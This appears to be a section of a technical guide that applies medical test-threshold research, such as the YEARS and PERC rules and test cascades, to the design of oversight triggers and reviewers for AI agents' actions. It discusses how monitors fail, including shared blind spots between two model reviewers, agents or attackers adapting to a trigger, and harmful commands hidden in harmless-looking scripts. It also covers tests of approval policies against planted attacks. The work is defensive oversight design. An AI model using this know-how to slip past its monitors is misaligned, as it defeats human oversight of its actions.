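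Jeffrey Kline's group used Pauker and Kassirer's method to find the probability of a clot below which doctors should not even begin testing. It was 1.8%, according to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015). Below that, a positive D-dimer result would lead to a scan that is more likely to hurt the patient than to help. To identify such patients, the group listed eight conditions, including being under 50, having a normal pulse and not coughing up blood. Among patients who met all eight and whose doctors already thought a clot unlikely, 1.4% had one. That is below the threshold, although the confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%.

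In this calculation, c is mostly the medical harm that testing causes. Freund and colleagues cite an estimate that testing 10,000 patients who meet all eight conditions would find about 30 clots and cause about 73 serious adverse events, 36 of them fatal. These numbers have very wide ranges (4 to 69 for the deaths), but they suggest that a test with a small risk can do net harm when the disease is rare enough. Checks on agents can also have side effects. For example, sending a command and its files to an outside reviewer can expose private data.

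In two early European studies, 5.4% and 6.7% of patients who met all eight conditions had a clot. Clots were more common among the European patients, and the researchers had applied the list to everyone with a suspected clot, even when doctors thought one likely. A later French trial used the list only for patients whose doctors judged the risk low. Roy and colleagues report that the share of patients who had a scan fell from 23% to 13% and that the approach was safe. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* still reserve the list for patients with a very low prior probability of a clot.

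### The YEARS rule

The YEARS rule is a more recent way of deciding whom to scan. The doctor checks whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, whether they are coughing up blood, and whether a clot in the lung is the most likely explanation. If any of these is true, the patient needs a scan when D-dimer is at least 500 nanograms per milliliter. If none is true, the cut-off is 1,000. The rule therefore requires stronger evidence from the blood test when the prior probability of a clot is lower.

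Roy and colleagues summarize the original hospital study of 3,465 patients, in which the rule made a scan unnecessary for 46%. Over the next three months, 0.61% of the patients without a diagnosed clot turned out to have one. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule in Dutch primary care, where clots are rarer. The researchers analyzed 748 patients with a suspected clot and asked the patients' family doctors three months later what the final diagnosis had been.

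| YEARS result | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan needed | 38 | 107 | 145 |
| Clot ruled out | 3 | 600 | 603 |
| Total | 41 | 707 | 748 |

Following the rule would have spared 603 of the 748 patients (81%) a scan. Three of those 603 (0.50%, confidence interval 0.13% to 1.57%) had a clot, none of them fatal. But most of the family doctors had no instruction to follow the rule and decided for themselves whom to refer. Two of the three patients whose clots the rule would have missed went to a specialist at the start anyway, and a scan found the clot. The study therefore shows what the rule would have recommended more clearly than what happens to patients when doctors follow it.

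The 0.50% miss rate and the 93% sensitivity reflect the same three missed patients. The miss rate looks better because it is a share of the 603 patients who were ruled out, while sensitivity is based on the 41 who had clots. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a trigger that never fires catches none of them, yet its miss rate by the medical definition is 0.1%, one-fifth that of YEARS. A team that reports only how much harm remains among the unflagged actions can therefore make a useless trigger look excellent.

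The base-rate problem applies here too. Of the Dutch patients who needed a scan, 26% had a clot. But if only 0.1% of an agent's actions were harmful, a check with the same accuracy would flag about 160 actions for every harmful one it caught.

All three missed clots were among the 134 patients who had none of the three signs and a D-dimer level between 500 and 1,000. The rule excused these patients from a scan only because of its higher cut-off, and 2.2% of them had a clot. The other 469 patients in the ruled-out group had no clots. The higher cut-off therefore avoided about 45 scans for each clot missed. Anyone deciding whether to loosen a trigger should look at the miss rate in this marginal group, because the 0.50% average for the whole ruled-out group is much lower.

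### The same rule with different patients

Martens, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms*, applied YEARS to 188 outpatients who had previously had a clot and now had symptoms of a new one. Of these patients, 31% had a clot in the lung. The miss rate was 2.4% (2 of 83 patients), and among those not taking blood thinners it was 6.9% (2 of 29). They concluded that the miss rate exceeded the safety margin. With only two misses, the estimates are very rough, and the intervals reach 8.4% and 22%. The researchers also calculated the scores afterwards, from information hospitals had recorded while following their own procedures.

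The rule was no worse at detecting clots in these patients. Its sensitivity was 97%, compared with 93% in Dutch primary care, though the figures are too imprecise to show a real difference. The miss rate probably rose because the prior was higher. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same as in primary care, Bayes' theorem would give a miss rate of about 3.7% in a group where 31% have a clot, which is higher than the rate Martens and colleagues observed.

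*Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, which pools patient data from 23 studies, starts from the hypothesis that the best strategy depends on how common clots are, what other conditions the patients have, and how experienced their doctors are. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) gives pooled results for rules that, like YEARS, adjust the D-dimer cut-off to the prior probability of a clot.

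| Setting | Patients spared a scan | Miss rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 62% | 0.4% |
| Patients referred to a hospital | 49% | 3.0% |
| Hospital inpatients and nursing homes | 19% | 4.1% |

In the last group, the rules avoided the fewest scans and missed the most clots per patient spared a scan. Righini and colleagues recommend a more cautious, age-based cut-off wherever more than 15% of patients are likely to have a clot.

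Like the prior, a test's accuracy can change. Sensitivity and specificity can vary with age, symptoms and medical history. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that they depend only on whether the patient has the disease. A doctor who uses the published figures may therefore calculate the wrong probability after the test. The specificity of YEARS was 85% in Dutch primary care but 65% in patients with earlier clots.

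A team that moves a trigger from one kind of agent work to another should expect both problems. If harmful actions are ten times as common in the new setting, about ten times as many will get past the trigger, even if it is as accurate as before. It may well be less accurate, since bad deletions and bad payments have different warning signs.

### Where do the benefit and the loss come from?

Everything so far takes b and l as known, but in practice doctors find them hard to state. de Rooij and colleagues compare two ways of finding the probability of tuberculosis at which clinicians should treat it. When researchers asked health workers directly, a group of 28 in Rwanda gave an average of 52.5%, and a group of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave 25%. When researchers calculated the threshold from the harms of the disease and of the treatment, most results were between 2% and 6%.

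The gap is large enough to change most decisions. At a threshold of 25%, a missed case counts as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while at 2.5% it counts as 39 times as bad. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians feel more responsible for a death they cause by treating than for one they allow by not treating. In Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which still left most of the gap unexplained. The calculation may leave out things that matter, or the clinicians may give too much weight to blame.

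Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) tried to make the judgment more explicit in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Groups of postgraduate health students listed every harm from acting wrongly and from wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms, and the share given to the harms of acting wrongly became the threshold. This is l / (l + b) in another form. For the decision to treat drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups' thresholds were close to 50%, but when some of the same students judged descriptions of individual patients, their choices implied a threshold of 36%. For a decision about switching HIV drugs, one group's threshold was 24% and another's was more than 40%. Jacobs and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for determining which is right.

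An engineering team could run the same exercise in an hour. In the deletion example, the students' method would give 2 points to a needless block and 98 to a lost code branch. If colleagues' answers for the needless block range from 2 to 20, they disagree about the stakes, and improving the trigger won't settle that.

Doctors can also get b wrong by counting a probability twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that this can happen because doctors often define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent. Suppose 10% of untreated patients will have another clot, a drug prevents 80% of those clots, and it causes equally serious bleeding in 2% of patients. The drug prevents harm in 8% of patients and causes it in 2%, so it is worth taking. But a doctor who enters the 10% as the probability of disease, and also uses the 8% as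 the benefit of treating the disease, gets a threshold of 2/8, or 25%. Since 10% is below 25%, the doctor would withhold a useful drug.

The same mistake is easy to make with an agent's logs. If 1% of past deletions each led to 1,000 minutes of repairs, the average loss is 10 minutes per deletion. A team that uses this average as b and 1% as p counts the probability twice. Its threshold for blocking would be 20/30, or 67%, instead of 2.0%, and it would rarely block anything. The team can avoid this by defining harm first and then estimating b only from the cases in which that harm occurred.

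Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, partly because its results seemed implausible compared with how doctors actually practice. Double counting and unstated values may explain some of the mismatch.

### Results that are more than a yes or a no

The formulas give each test one sensitivity and one specificity, as if its result could only be positive or negative. Many tests return a number or a grade, and the doctor decides where to draw the line. Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, proves that fixing this line in advance makes the range for testing too narrow. The calculated lower threshold is too high, the upper one is too low, or both, so doctors who follow the formulas will test too little.

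An invented check on the deletion, which returns red, amber or green, shows how this happens.

| Result | Harmful deletions | Harmless deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 5% |
| Amber | 9% | 25% |
| Green | 1% | 70% |

If the overseer blocks only on red, the check has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as before, and its upper threshold is 11.8%. A deletion with a 20% chance of harm is above that threshold, so by the formula, blocking it unchecked is better. If the overseer instead blocks on red or amber and runs the command only on green, the sensitivity is 99%, the specificity is 70%, and the upper threshold is 37.5%. Checking the deletion then saves an average of 4.2 minutes compared with blocking it unchecked, even after subtracting the 5 minutes the check takes.

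The cut-off on the result should therefore depend on the prior. A suspicious action should run only if the result is very clean, and an ordinary one should be blocked only if the result is very bad. YEARS does this with its two D-dimer cut-offs. Many automatic reviewers of agent actions could do the same, if they return a risk score and the system doesn't reduce it to "allow" or "deny" too early.

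Mungan's result concerns what the model recommends, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that doctors, who mostly weren't using the model, order too many scans for lung clots. They may do so partly because they overestimate p. Primary care practitioners in a survey reported by Physician's Weekly overestimated the probability of disease before testing in every scenario. They also overrated some tests. Their answers implied that an abnormal exercise stress test multiplies the odds of heart disease by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7.

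Overtesting and undertesting can happen in the same hospital. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* models each doctor as ordering a scan for a lung clot when the patient's risk exceeds that doctor's own threshold. On this view, a doctor who tests too many patients has set the threshold too low. However, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used machine learning to predict patients' risk of a heart attack and found that doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk while leaving others at predictably high risk untested. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because the doctors are ranking the patients wrongly. If an oversight trigger ranks an AI agent's decisions wrongly in the same way, changing its cut-off will only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

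### How agents differ from patients

Pauker and Kassirer's model does not allow for the possibility that attackers and agents may adapt to a trigger (see "Can a trigger be gamed?"). If they adapt, the value of p for unflagged actions can rise, and a threshold that was right when the team calculated it becomes too lenient. Blood clots don't adapt in this way, so publishing the YEARS criteria did not make them more common in people with low D-dimer levels.

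Agents also change faster than patients do. Researchers could test YEARS in one hospital population, then in primary care, then in people with earlier clots, over nearly a decade, while the human body stayed the same. A new version of an agent's model can arrive within months, behave differently and make different mistakes. Each version is in effect a new population, so the miss rate measured on an earlier one may not apply.

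The most practical difference is that agents' base rates are poorly known. Researchers in the clot studies could measure base rates because they followed up patients whether or not they had a scan. Few teams similarly follow up the actions their trigger lets through (see "How can harm on the unchecked branch be found?"), and the rest can only guess at p.

How much an error in the guess matters depends on where the guess falls. The range in the deletion example, from 0.67% to 11.8%, is wide enough that an estimate of 2.8% could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and the check would still be worthwhile. But most of an agent's actions are far less risky than a bulk deletion, and the choice is between running them and checking them. If a team knows only that p is between 0.2% and 2%, the lower threshold of 0.67% falls inside that range, and the team can't use the formula to decide.

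*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* examines decision-makers who dislike not knowing the odds. When the probability of disease is itself uncertain, they are more inclined to test if they would otherwise not treat, and less inclined to test if they would otherwise treat. Both thresholds therefore fall, as they do when the harm is worse. A cautious overseer who distrusts the estimate of p would check some actions that would run unchecked under the standard formula, and block some that would be sent for a check.

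## In what order should cheap and expensive checks be run?

The five-minute check on the branch deletion is worth running only if the chance of harm is above 0.67%, and most of an agent's actions are safer than that. Running a quicker check first can make the five-minute check worthwhile. Suppose a small model reads each deletion command in six seconds (0.1 minutes), with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and only the commands it flags go on to the five-minute check. In this arrangement, called a *cascade*, the small model is the screen that triggers the five-minute check.

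### Block if both flag, or if either does?

A team with two checks has to decide what happens when they disagree. Böttcher and Felder give formulas for two rules. One rule blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so the second check runs only when the first has flagged the action. The other blocks an action if either check flags it, so the second check runs only when the first has not flagged the action.

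| | Both must flag | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sensitivity | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) |
| Combined specificity | 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |
| Expected cost | c₁ + P(first flags) × c₂ | c₁ + P(first passes) × c₂ |

The chance that the first check flags an action is p × Se₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁). The formulas assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently, both among harmful actions and among harmless ones.

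The next table applies them to the deletion at p = 1%, in minutes per deletion. Without any check, the overseer would run the command.

| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Value | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute check alone | 90% | 95% | 8.01 | 5.00 | 3.01 |
| Screen alone | 95% | 90% | 7.52 | 0.10 | 7.42 |
| Both must flag, screen first | 85.5% | 99.5% | 8.45 | 0.64 | 7.81 |
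| Both must flag, five-minute check first | 85.5% | 99.5% | 8.45 | 5.01 | 3.45 |
| Either is enough, screen first | 99.5% | 85.5% | 7.08 | 4.56 | 2.52 |

The third and fourth rows have the same sensitivity, specificity and value because the same deletions are blocked whichever check goes first. The order only affects how often the second check runs. The screen flags 10.85% of deletions, so the five-minute check takes an average of 0.54 minutes per deletion when it goes second and 5 minutes when it goes first.

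When both checks must flag an action, a pass ends the process, so the cost formula implies that the check with the lower ratio of cost to chance of passing the action should go first. Here that ratio is 0.11 for the screen and 5.3 for the five-minute check. When either flag is enough, a flag ends the process, so the cost is divided by the chance of a flag instead. A cheap check can therefore be worth running first even if it is inaccurate. In Böttcher and Felder's example of coronary artery disease, some patients do best with a treadmill test first and a CT scan of the heart's arteries only if the treadmill test finds nothing. The treadmill test is much less accurate than the scan, but it costs $100 rather than $394.

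The cascade also lowers the probability of harm at which checking becomes worthwhile, from 0.67% to about 0.08%. A flag from the screen multiplies the odds of harm by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). If a deletion has a 0.1% chance of harm, a flag raises that chance to 0.94%, which is high enough to justify a five-minute check.

The table contains a less welcome result for anyone who has just built a cascade. At p = 1%, the screen alone gains 7.42 minutes, so adding the five-minute check improves the total by only 0.39. The second stage mostly rescues harmless commands that the screen has flagged, and a needless block wastes just 20 minutes. Which procedure is best depends on p:

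| Probability of harm | Best procedure |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | Run without checking |
| 0.08% to 1.4% | Screen, then check what it flags |
| 1.4% to 10.8% | Screen, and block what it flags |
| 10.8% to 70% | Screen, block what it flags, and check what it passes |
| Above 70% | Block without checking |

Each row comes from updating p after the screen and then applying the thresholds for the five-minute check, 0.67% and 11.8%. If p starts above 1.4%, for instance, a flag from the screen raises the chance of harm past 11.8%, where it is better to block the command immediately. If p starts above 10.8%, the chance of harm stays above 0.67% even after a pass, so commands that pass still need the five-minute check.

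Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern in real tests for prostate cancer. If the benefit of treatment is about 2.85 times the loss from treating a healthy man, requiring two positive blood tests before treatment is best when the probability of cancer is between 12% and 27%. Using one test is best from 27% to 44%, and from 44% to 63%, a positive result on either of the two tests should be enough to treat.

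### What the first stage misses

If a cascade blocks an action only when both checks flag it, the second check cannot catch a harmful action that the first one passed. Out of 100 harmful deletions, the screen misses 5, and the five-minute check then misses 9.5 of the remaining 95. The cascade lets 14.5 through, compared with 10 for the five-minute check alone. Even with a perfect reviewer in place of the second check, 5 would still get through.

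The net gain can obscure how much harm a screen misses. At p = 1%, a cascade whose screen caught only 42% of harmful deletions would still have a slightly higher net gain than checking every deletion for five minutes, because it would save so much time. A team that looks only at average minutes might accept that screen, even though more than half the harm would get through.

The worse the potential harm from an action, the fewer checks should be able to clear it. Böttcher and Felder show this with three tests for colorectal cancer: a $19 stool test for blood, a $649 stool test for DNA, and a $1,400 colonoscopy, which carries a small risk of injury. For a person with a 2% chance of the disease, doctors should require all three tests to be positive before treating if the benefit of treating a sick person is less than 2.33 times the loss from treating a healthy one. Only 1.7% of people would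 then need the colonoscopy. For ratios between 2.33 and 20, two positive stool tests are enough, and above 20, a positive result on the cheap stool test is enough. Sensitivity rises from 61% to 68% when doctors drop the colonoscopy, and to 73% when they also drop the DNA test.

The same pattern holds for the deletion. If the harm were ten times worse, the cascade would be the best procedure only for probabilities between 0.008% and 0.15%. Above 0.15%, the system should block whatever the screen flags.

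A designer can also make the first stage deliberately oversensitive. In a cascade, most false alarms waste five minutes of checking instead of causing a 20-minute block, so the designer can tolerate more of them than if first-stage flags blocked actions directly. Claude Code's two-stage classifier is a cascade of this kind (see "How do coding agents in use decide what to check?").

With three checks, an overseer can also go with the majority and run the third check only if the first two disagree. By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, this would raise both sensitivity and specificity for the colorectal tests to about 95% or more, although no single test exceeds 90% on both. An overseer could use two models as the first two checks and send only their disagreements to a person.

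### Learning the order from past cases

A team can easily compare every procedure by hand when there are only two checks, but with ten, each of which might make some of the others unnecessary, it needs a method that finds a good order from data. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there were AI agents to oversee, mostly using medical tests as the example.

Turney's *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) used decision trees, which start with one test, use each result to choose the next, and end in a diagnosis. Turney scored a tree by following each patient through it and adding up the price of the tests, plus a penalty if the diagnosis was wrong. Earlier methods had usually counted either the price of tests or the penalty for errors, but not both.

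Turney's scoring includes two complications that also matter for agents. The first is that tests can share a cost, so a second blood test is cheaper once a nurse has drawn blood for the first. Similarly, a reviewer who has already read an agent's task and recent actions can judge another command from the same session faster, so the second review should count as less than five minutes.

The second complication is delay. If a laboratory returns results the next day, the doctor has to order and pay for every blood test that might be needed. Turney therefore recommends doing the immediate tests first, because their results can influence the choice of delayed ones, but not the reverse. Human review is like a delayed test when the reviewer won't answer until morning. If a deletion may need approval from both a security engineer and the colleague who wrote the code, asking one after the other could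 take two nights. Asking both at once is faster but sometimes wastes one person's time.

Turney's program, ICET, combined a simple tree-building method with a genetic algorithm. The tree builder looked only one test ahead, so it could choose a series of cheap tests to avoid an expensive one and then need the expensive one anyway. To correct for this, the genetic algorithm gave the tree builder false test prices, repeatedly varied them, and kept those that led to the cheapest trees overall. On five sets of medical data, ICET had the lowest average cost of the five methods Turney compared. It was also the only one that spent more on tests when mistakes became more expensive.

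### Planning with incomplete information

Researchers now call the general problem *active feature acquisition*. A feature is any fact about a case that can be obtained at a cost, such as a test result. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe it as planning under partial observation. The planner knows the results so far but not the true answer or the results still to come. At each step, it can buy another feature or stop and decide. The aim is to minimize

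expected loss from wrong decisions + α × expected cost of the features

where α sets how heavily the cost counts. There may also be a hard limit on spending for each case.

The best plan satisfies a recursive rule:

Value now = the larger of (value of stopping) and (best over all checks of: −cost of the check + expected value after its result)

A planner can solve this by working backward from the situations where no checks remain. This method produced the table of best procedures for the deletion, which covered two checks. But the number of situations grows quickly with the number of checks. Each yes-or-no check is either positive, negative or not yet run, so ten checks give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, situations, and 20 checks give about 3.5 billion. Aronsson and colleagues note that finding the best plan is intractable in general, even when all the probabilities are given.

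The planning problem is smaller if the checks' errors are independent once we know whether the action is harmful, because the planner then needs to track only the current p and which checks have already run. A cascade simplifies the problem further by fixing the order in advance, so the planner only decides when to stop.

Most methods for learning a policy need past cases in which every feature is known. Medical records rarely provide this, because they contain only the tests that doctors ordered. Agent logs have the same gap if people reviewed only the flagged actions. Aronsson and colleagues warn that when a feature is systematically missing from the records, nobody can reliably evaluate a policy that would have collected it.

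### The greedy rule, and where it fails

The usual shortcut is a greedy rule, which looks only one check ahead. For each available check, it divides the expected gain from deciding after that one result by the check's cost. It runs the check with the highest ratio, updates p and repeats, stopping when no remaining check has an expected gain greater than its cost.

At p = 1%, the screen is worth 7.52 minutes and takes 0.1 minutes, a ratio of 75. The five-minute check is worth 8.01 minutes, a ratio of 1.6, so the screen goes first. If the screen passes the deletion, p falls to 0.06%. A flag from the five-minute check could then raise p only to 1.0%, still below the 2.0% threshold for blocking. That check therefore has no value, and the command runs without it.

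If the screen flags the deletion, p rises to 8.8%, and without more information the overseer would block it. The five-minute check is now worth 8.6 minutes because it may clear a harmless command, so the rule calls for it. If the check also flags the deletion, p rises to 63% and the system blocks the command; if the deletion passes, p falls to 1.0% and the command runs. The greedy rule therefore produces the same sequence as the cascade, although no one specified that sequence.

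The greedy rule fails at p = 0.1%. Neither the five-minute check nor the screen has value alone, since a flag from the screen would raise p only to 0.9%, so the rule lets every deletion run unchecked. But if both checks flag the same deletion, p is 15% and the overseer should block it. The cascade saves 0.15 minutes per deletion, or about 25 hours over 10,000 deletions, and a rule that looked two checks ahead would find it.

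In a purer version of the problem, an agent proposes to wipe one of two databases, and the team often swaps which one is live. One check shows which database the command would wipe, and another shows which is live. Each takes a minute and is always right. The chance of harm is 50% and stays at 50% after either check alone. With the same losses as before, the overseer would block the command, at an expected loss of 10 minutes. Running both checks takes 2 minutes and removes that loss, but the greedy rule runs neither because neither reduces the loss on its own. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) uses a similar abstract case to show that a greedy rule can stop when further checks are still worthwhile.

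Milder forms can appear in ordinary models. Bingham considers an outcome that is the sum of two independent quantities and random noise, all with the same variance. Measuring both quantities together gives about 35% more information about the outcome than the total from measuring each alone.

Most of this research measures gain as *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer, rather than as minutes or money saved. This measure is convenient because it doesn't require anyone to state the losses, but it treats all uncertainty alike. For example, a check that moves p from 40% to 60% may not affect a decision whose threshold is 2.0%.

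Information gain does have a partial guarantee. Bingham proves that when features are independent given the answer, each one adds less information as others accumulate. Greedily choosing a fixed number of equally expensive features then yields at least 63% of the most information that many features could provide. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that adapt to each result, or how much a check improves decisions. In this example, the screen and the five-minute check are independent, but neither has any value alone at p = 0.1%.

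### Greedy, planned and learned policies compared

In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the main types of policy on eleven data sets, including medical records, images and artificial problems. Three policies were greedy, and one planned ahead by weighing sets of further features together. Four used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, and two collected the same features for every case.

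The greedy policies were often among the best. The planner had a clear advantage on three of the data sets, one of them artificial, when the stopping point was left to the policy. Reinforcement learning can in principle discover long-range plans, but the learned policies generally did worse than the planner, and the results of many varied considerably between runs. When every case had the same fixed budget, acquiring the same features each time was among the best approaches for the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive-care data.

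Schütz and colleagues built a problem to show how much worse a greedy rule can do than the best plan. In it, one feature gives no information about the answer but shows which of several groups of features is worth looking at. They prove that with n groups (two or more) and no noise, the greedy rule needs 13(2n + 1)/16 features on average, while the best plan needs 3.25. With the five groups in their experiment, the greedy rule needs an average of 8.9. An overseer faces a similar problem when the type of task an agent is doing gives no information about harm but does show which checks are accurate for that task.

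Only one learned policy regularly acquired the signpost feature, and it didn't always do so first. Another learned policy and the planner never acquired it, but the planner still beat the greedy policies by choosing other combinations. So a training method may not find a better plan even when one exists.

Aronsson and colleagues also conclude that greedy methods often match or beat more complex ones. Their survey shares two authors with *AFABench* and cites it for the comparison, so it isn't independent support. They add that modern tests rarely include cost-sensitive decision trees like Turney's, so it is unclear how much the newer methods improve on them.

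Bingham studied a greedy rule that subtracts a penalty instead of dividing by cost. It buys the feature with the highest information gain − λ × cost, and stops when no feature scores above zero. The penalty λ is a price on spending, like the shadow price of a reviewer's time. Bingham proves a limit on how far this rule can fall short of the best policy under a hard budget:

Shortfall ≤ λ × unspent budget + greedy gap

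The greedy gap is how far the greedy rule falls short of the best possible total of information minus penalties. Bingham measured it on 600 small problems with four to six features whose costs varied up to twentyfold. The gap was zero in 97.3% of them. Dividing by cost led to the same purchases as subtracting a penalty in all 600. These results are encouraging for greedy rules, but Bingham compared them only with the best fixed set of features. The gap could be larger against the best plan that adapts to each result.

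Bingham also applied the rule to hospital records covering 202,971 admissions and 21 conditions, with a budget of $30 per admission. The full set of tests would have cost $409. A comparison on 2,000 patients separated the effect of test order from that of stopping early. Accuracy is macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every condition equal weight.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
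| Order by information gain, spend the budget | 0.194 | $29.05 |
| Order by gain minus penalty, spend the budget | 0.190 | $28.52 |
| Order by gain minus penalty, stop when no test scores above zero | 0.176 | $20.31 |

Changing the order of the checks made almost no difference, while stopping early cut the cost by 29% and lowered accuracy by 7%. Stopping early also explains the saving in the deletion example, where running the screen first cut the time from 5.01 minutes to 0.64. The screen goes first because it is quick and usually ends the process. If the system always ran both checks, their order would make no difference.

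A penalty that is too high can stop all testing. In the same sample, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.05 made the policy order no tests and predict from the base rates. Seven of the nine published methods that Bingham used for comparison stopped early in at least 87% of admissions, usually after ordering few tests or none. Bingham had not tuned many of them for these costs, so the comparison doesn't rank them fairly. Oversight could still fail in the same way, because when harm is rare, any single check can remove only a little uncertainty, and a greedy policy with a penalty that is slightly too high may check nothing.

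### When two checks share a blind spot

All the combined error rates so far multiply the rates of the separate checks, which assumes that the checks err independently. Böttcher and Felder list this assumption as a limitation and point out that makers of medical tests usually report each test's accuracy alone. For AI agents, the assumption is doubtful whenever both checks are language models reading the same command, because both might miss a deletion hidden inside a harmless-looking script.

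Without independence, the separate rates determine only a range. Out of 100 harmful deletions, the screen misses 5 and the five-minute check would miss 10. The cascade misses 10 in total if the 5 are all among the 10, and 15 if there is no overlap, so its sensitivity is between 85% and 90%. The same reasoning gives the other ranges.

| | If errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag: sensitivity | 85.5% | 85% to 90% |
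| Both must flag: specificity | 99.5% | 95% to 100% |
| Either is enough: sensitivity | 99.5% | 95% to 100% |
| Either is enough: specificity | 85.5% | 85% to 90% |

Shared blind spots raise the cascade's sensitivity a little, because the harmful actions missed by one check overlap with those missed by the other. The cascade does worse when the checks share false alarms. If every harmless command that sets off the five-minute check also sets off the screen, the cascade wrongly blocks 5% of harmless deletions instead of 0.5%. Its net gain at p = 1% then falls from 7.81 minutes to 6.92, less than the screen gains alone, and checking becomes worthwhile at p = 0.19% instead of 0.08%.

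Shared blind spots do the most damage when a team adds a second check to catch what the first misses, so that either flag is enough to block an action. If the checks have miss rates of 5% and 10%, only 0.5% of harmful actions get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when the second check misses everything the first one misses. If neither check can recognize 4% of harmful actions, and their errors on the rest are independent, about 4.1% get past both.

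A majority rule has the same weakness. If two models agree that a harmful action is safe, the action never reaches the person assigned to settle their disagreements.

A second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence. For example, a program that lists the unmerged work in each code branch doesn't depend on how the command is worded, whereas a second model reading the same text does. A team can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same set of known harmful actions. With 200 actions and the miss rates above, about one should get past both checks if their errors are independent, and about ten if their misses overlap completely. Running both checks on known harmless actions would reveal shared false alarms.

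## How can a system tell that a step is risky?

The cascade example assumed that the small model screening deletions had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Designers of real triggers have to find a signal that separates risky actions from safe ones and takes little compute. They can use fixed rules about types of action, deterministic checks of the command, the agent's own confidence, or the judgment of a separate model. These signals draw on different information and produce different errors.

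### Fixed rules about types of action

A rule table gives each type of action a risk level in advance, usually according to how hard the action is to undo. Looking up a level takes almost no time, and anyone on the team can read the table and dispute its ratings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), for example, sorts financial agents' actions into twelve classes. Drafting an email for a person is fully reversible, merging code is semi-reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible.

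Whether an action is reversible depends partly on who controls the thing it changes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. Deleting files from a remote store or code branches from a server is therefore irreversible if the system doesn't control that store or server. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also require that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, since deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it.

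Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five risk levels, from R0 for read-only actions to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and any action the rules don't cover. By default, a person has to approve every action at R2 or above. They tested this policy on recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, for about 22% of the agent's actions.

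Waghmare and Sufi could identify the responsible action in 29 of the runs in which a planted attack succeeded. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped 18 of those actions. Their system would have stopped all 29, with only nine more approval requests in the harmless runs than the rule would have made. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the system also treats a visit to an unapproved web address as a possible leak. All eleven extra catches depended on this treatment, so the perfect score may not carry over to other attacks.

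Rules are wrong mainly because they are coarse. Every bulk deletion of code branches gets the same level, even if the team merged those branches months ago. A level can also be wrong in special circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi had rated saving a change in Git as exactly reversible because a standard reset command undoes it, but when they tried the reset during an unfinished merge, it did not restore the merge. Restoring a saved copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later edits. People also disagree about the levels (see "How well do people review the actions they are sent?"). For 61 of 481 tools, using the tool makers' own safety labels instead of Waghmare and Sufi's ratings would have changed whether the tool needed approval.

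### Deterministic checks of the command

A deterministic check is an ordinary program that tests for a definite fault and always gives the same verdict in the same circumstances. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well such a program catches shell commands (text instructions to a computer) that are invalid as written. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools, including 1,986 valid examples written by people. Each of the others contained one of four planted errors, in equal numbers: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a long option the program doesn't accept, or a short option it doesn't accept.

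The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in 2.55 milliseconds. Its tests for syntax and missing programs caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the test for options, which compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text. When the list is incomplete, the checker flags working options that are missing from it.

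Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, presumably far more than a real agent would produce. If only 1% were invalid, about 9% of the checker's flags would be correct. Flags for broken syntax or a missing program would still be reliable, so Althoubi recommends blocking commands with those errors and only warning about options. Letting one ambiguous form of option through reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% with no loss of sensitivity, but none of the planted errors took that form, so the test could not have shown a loss.

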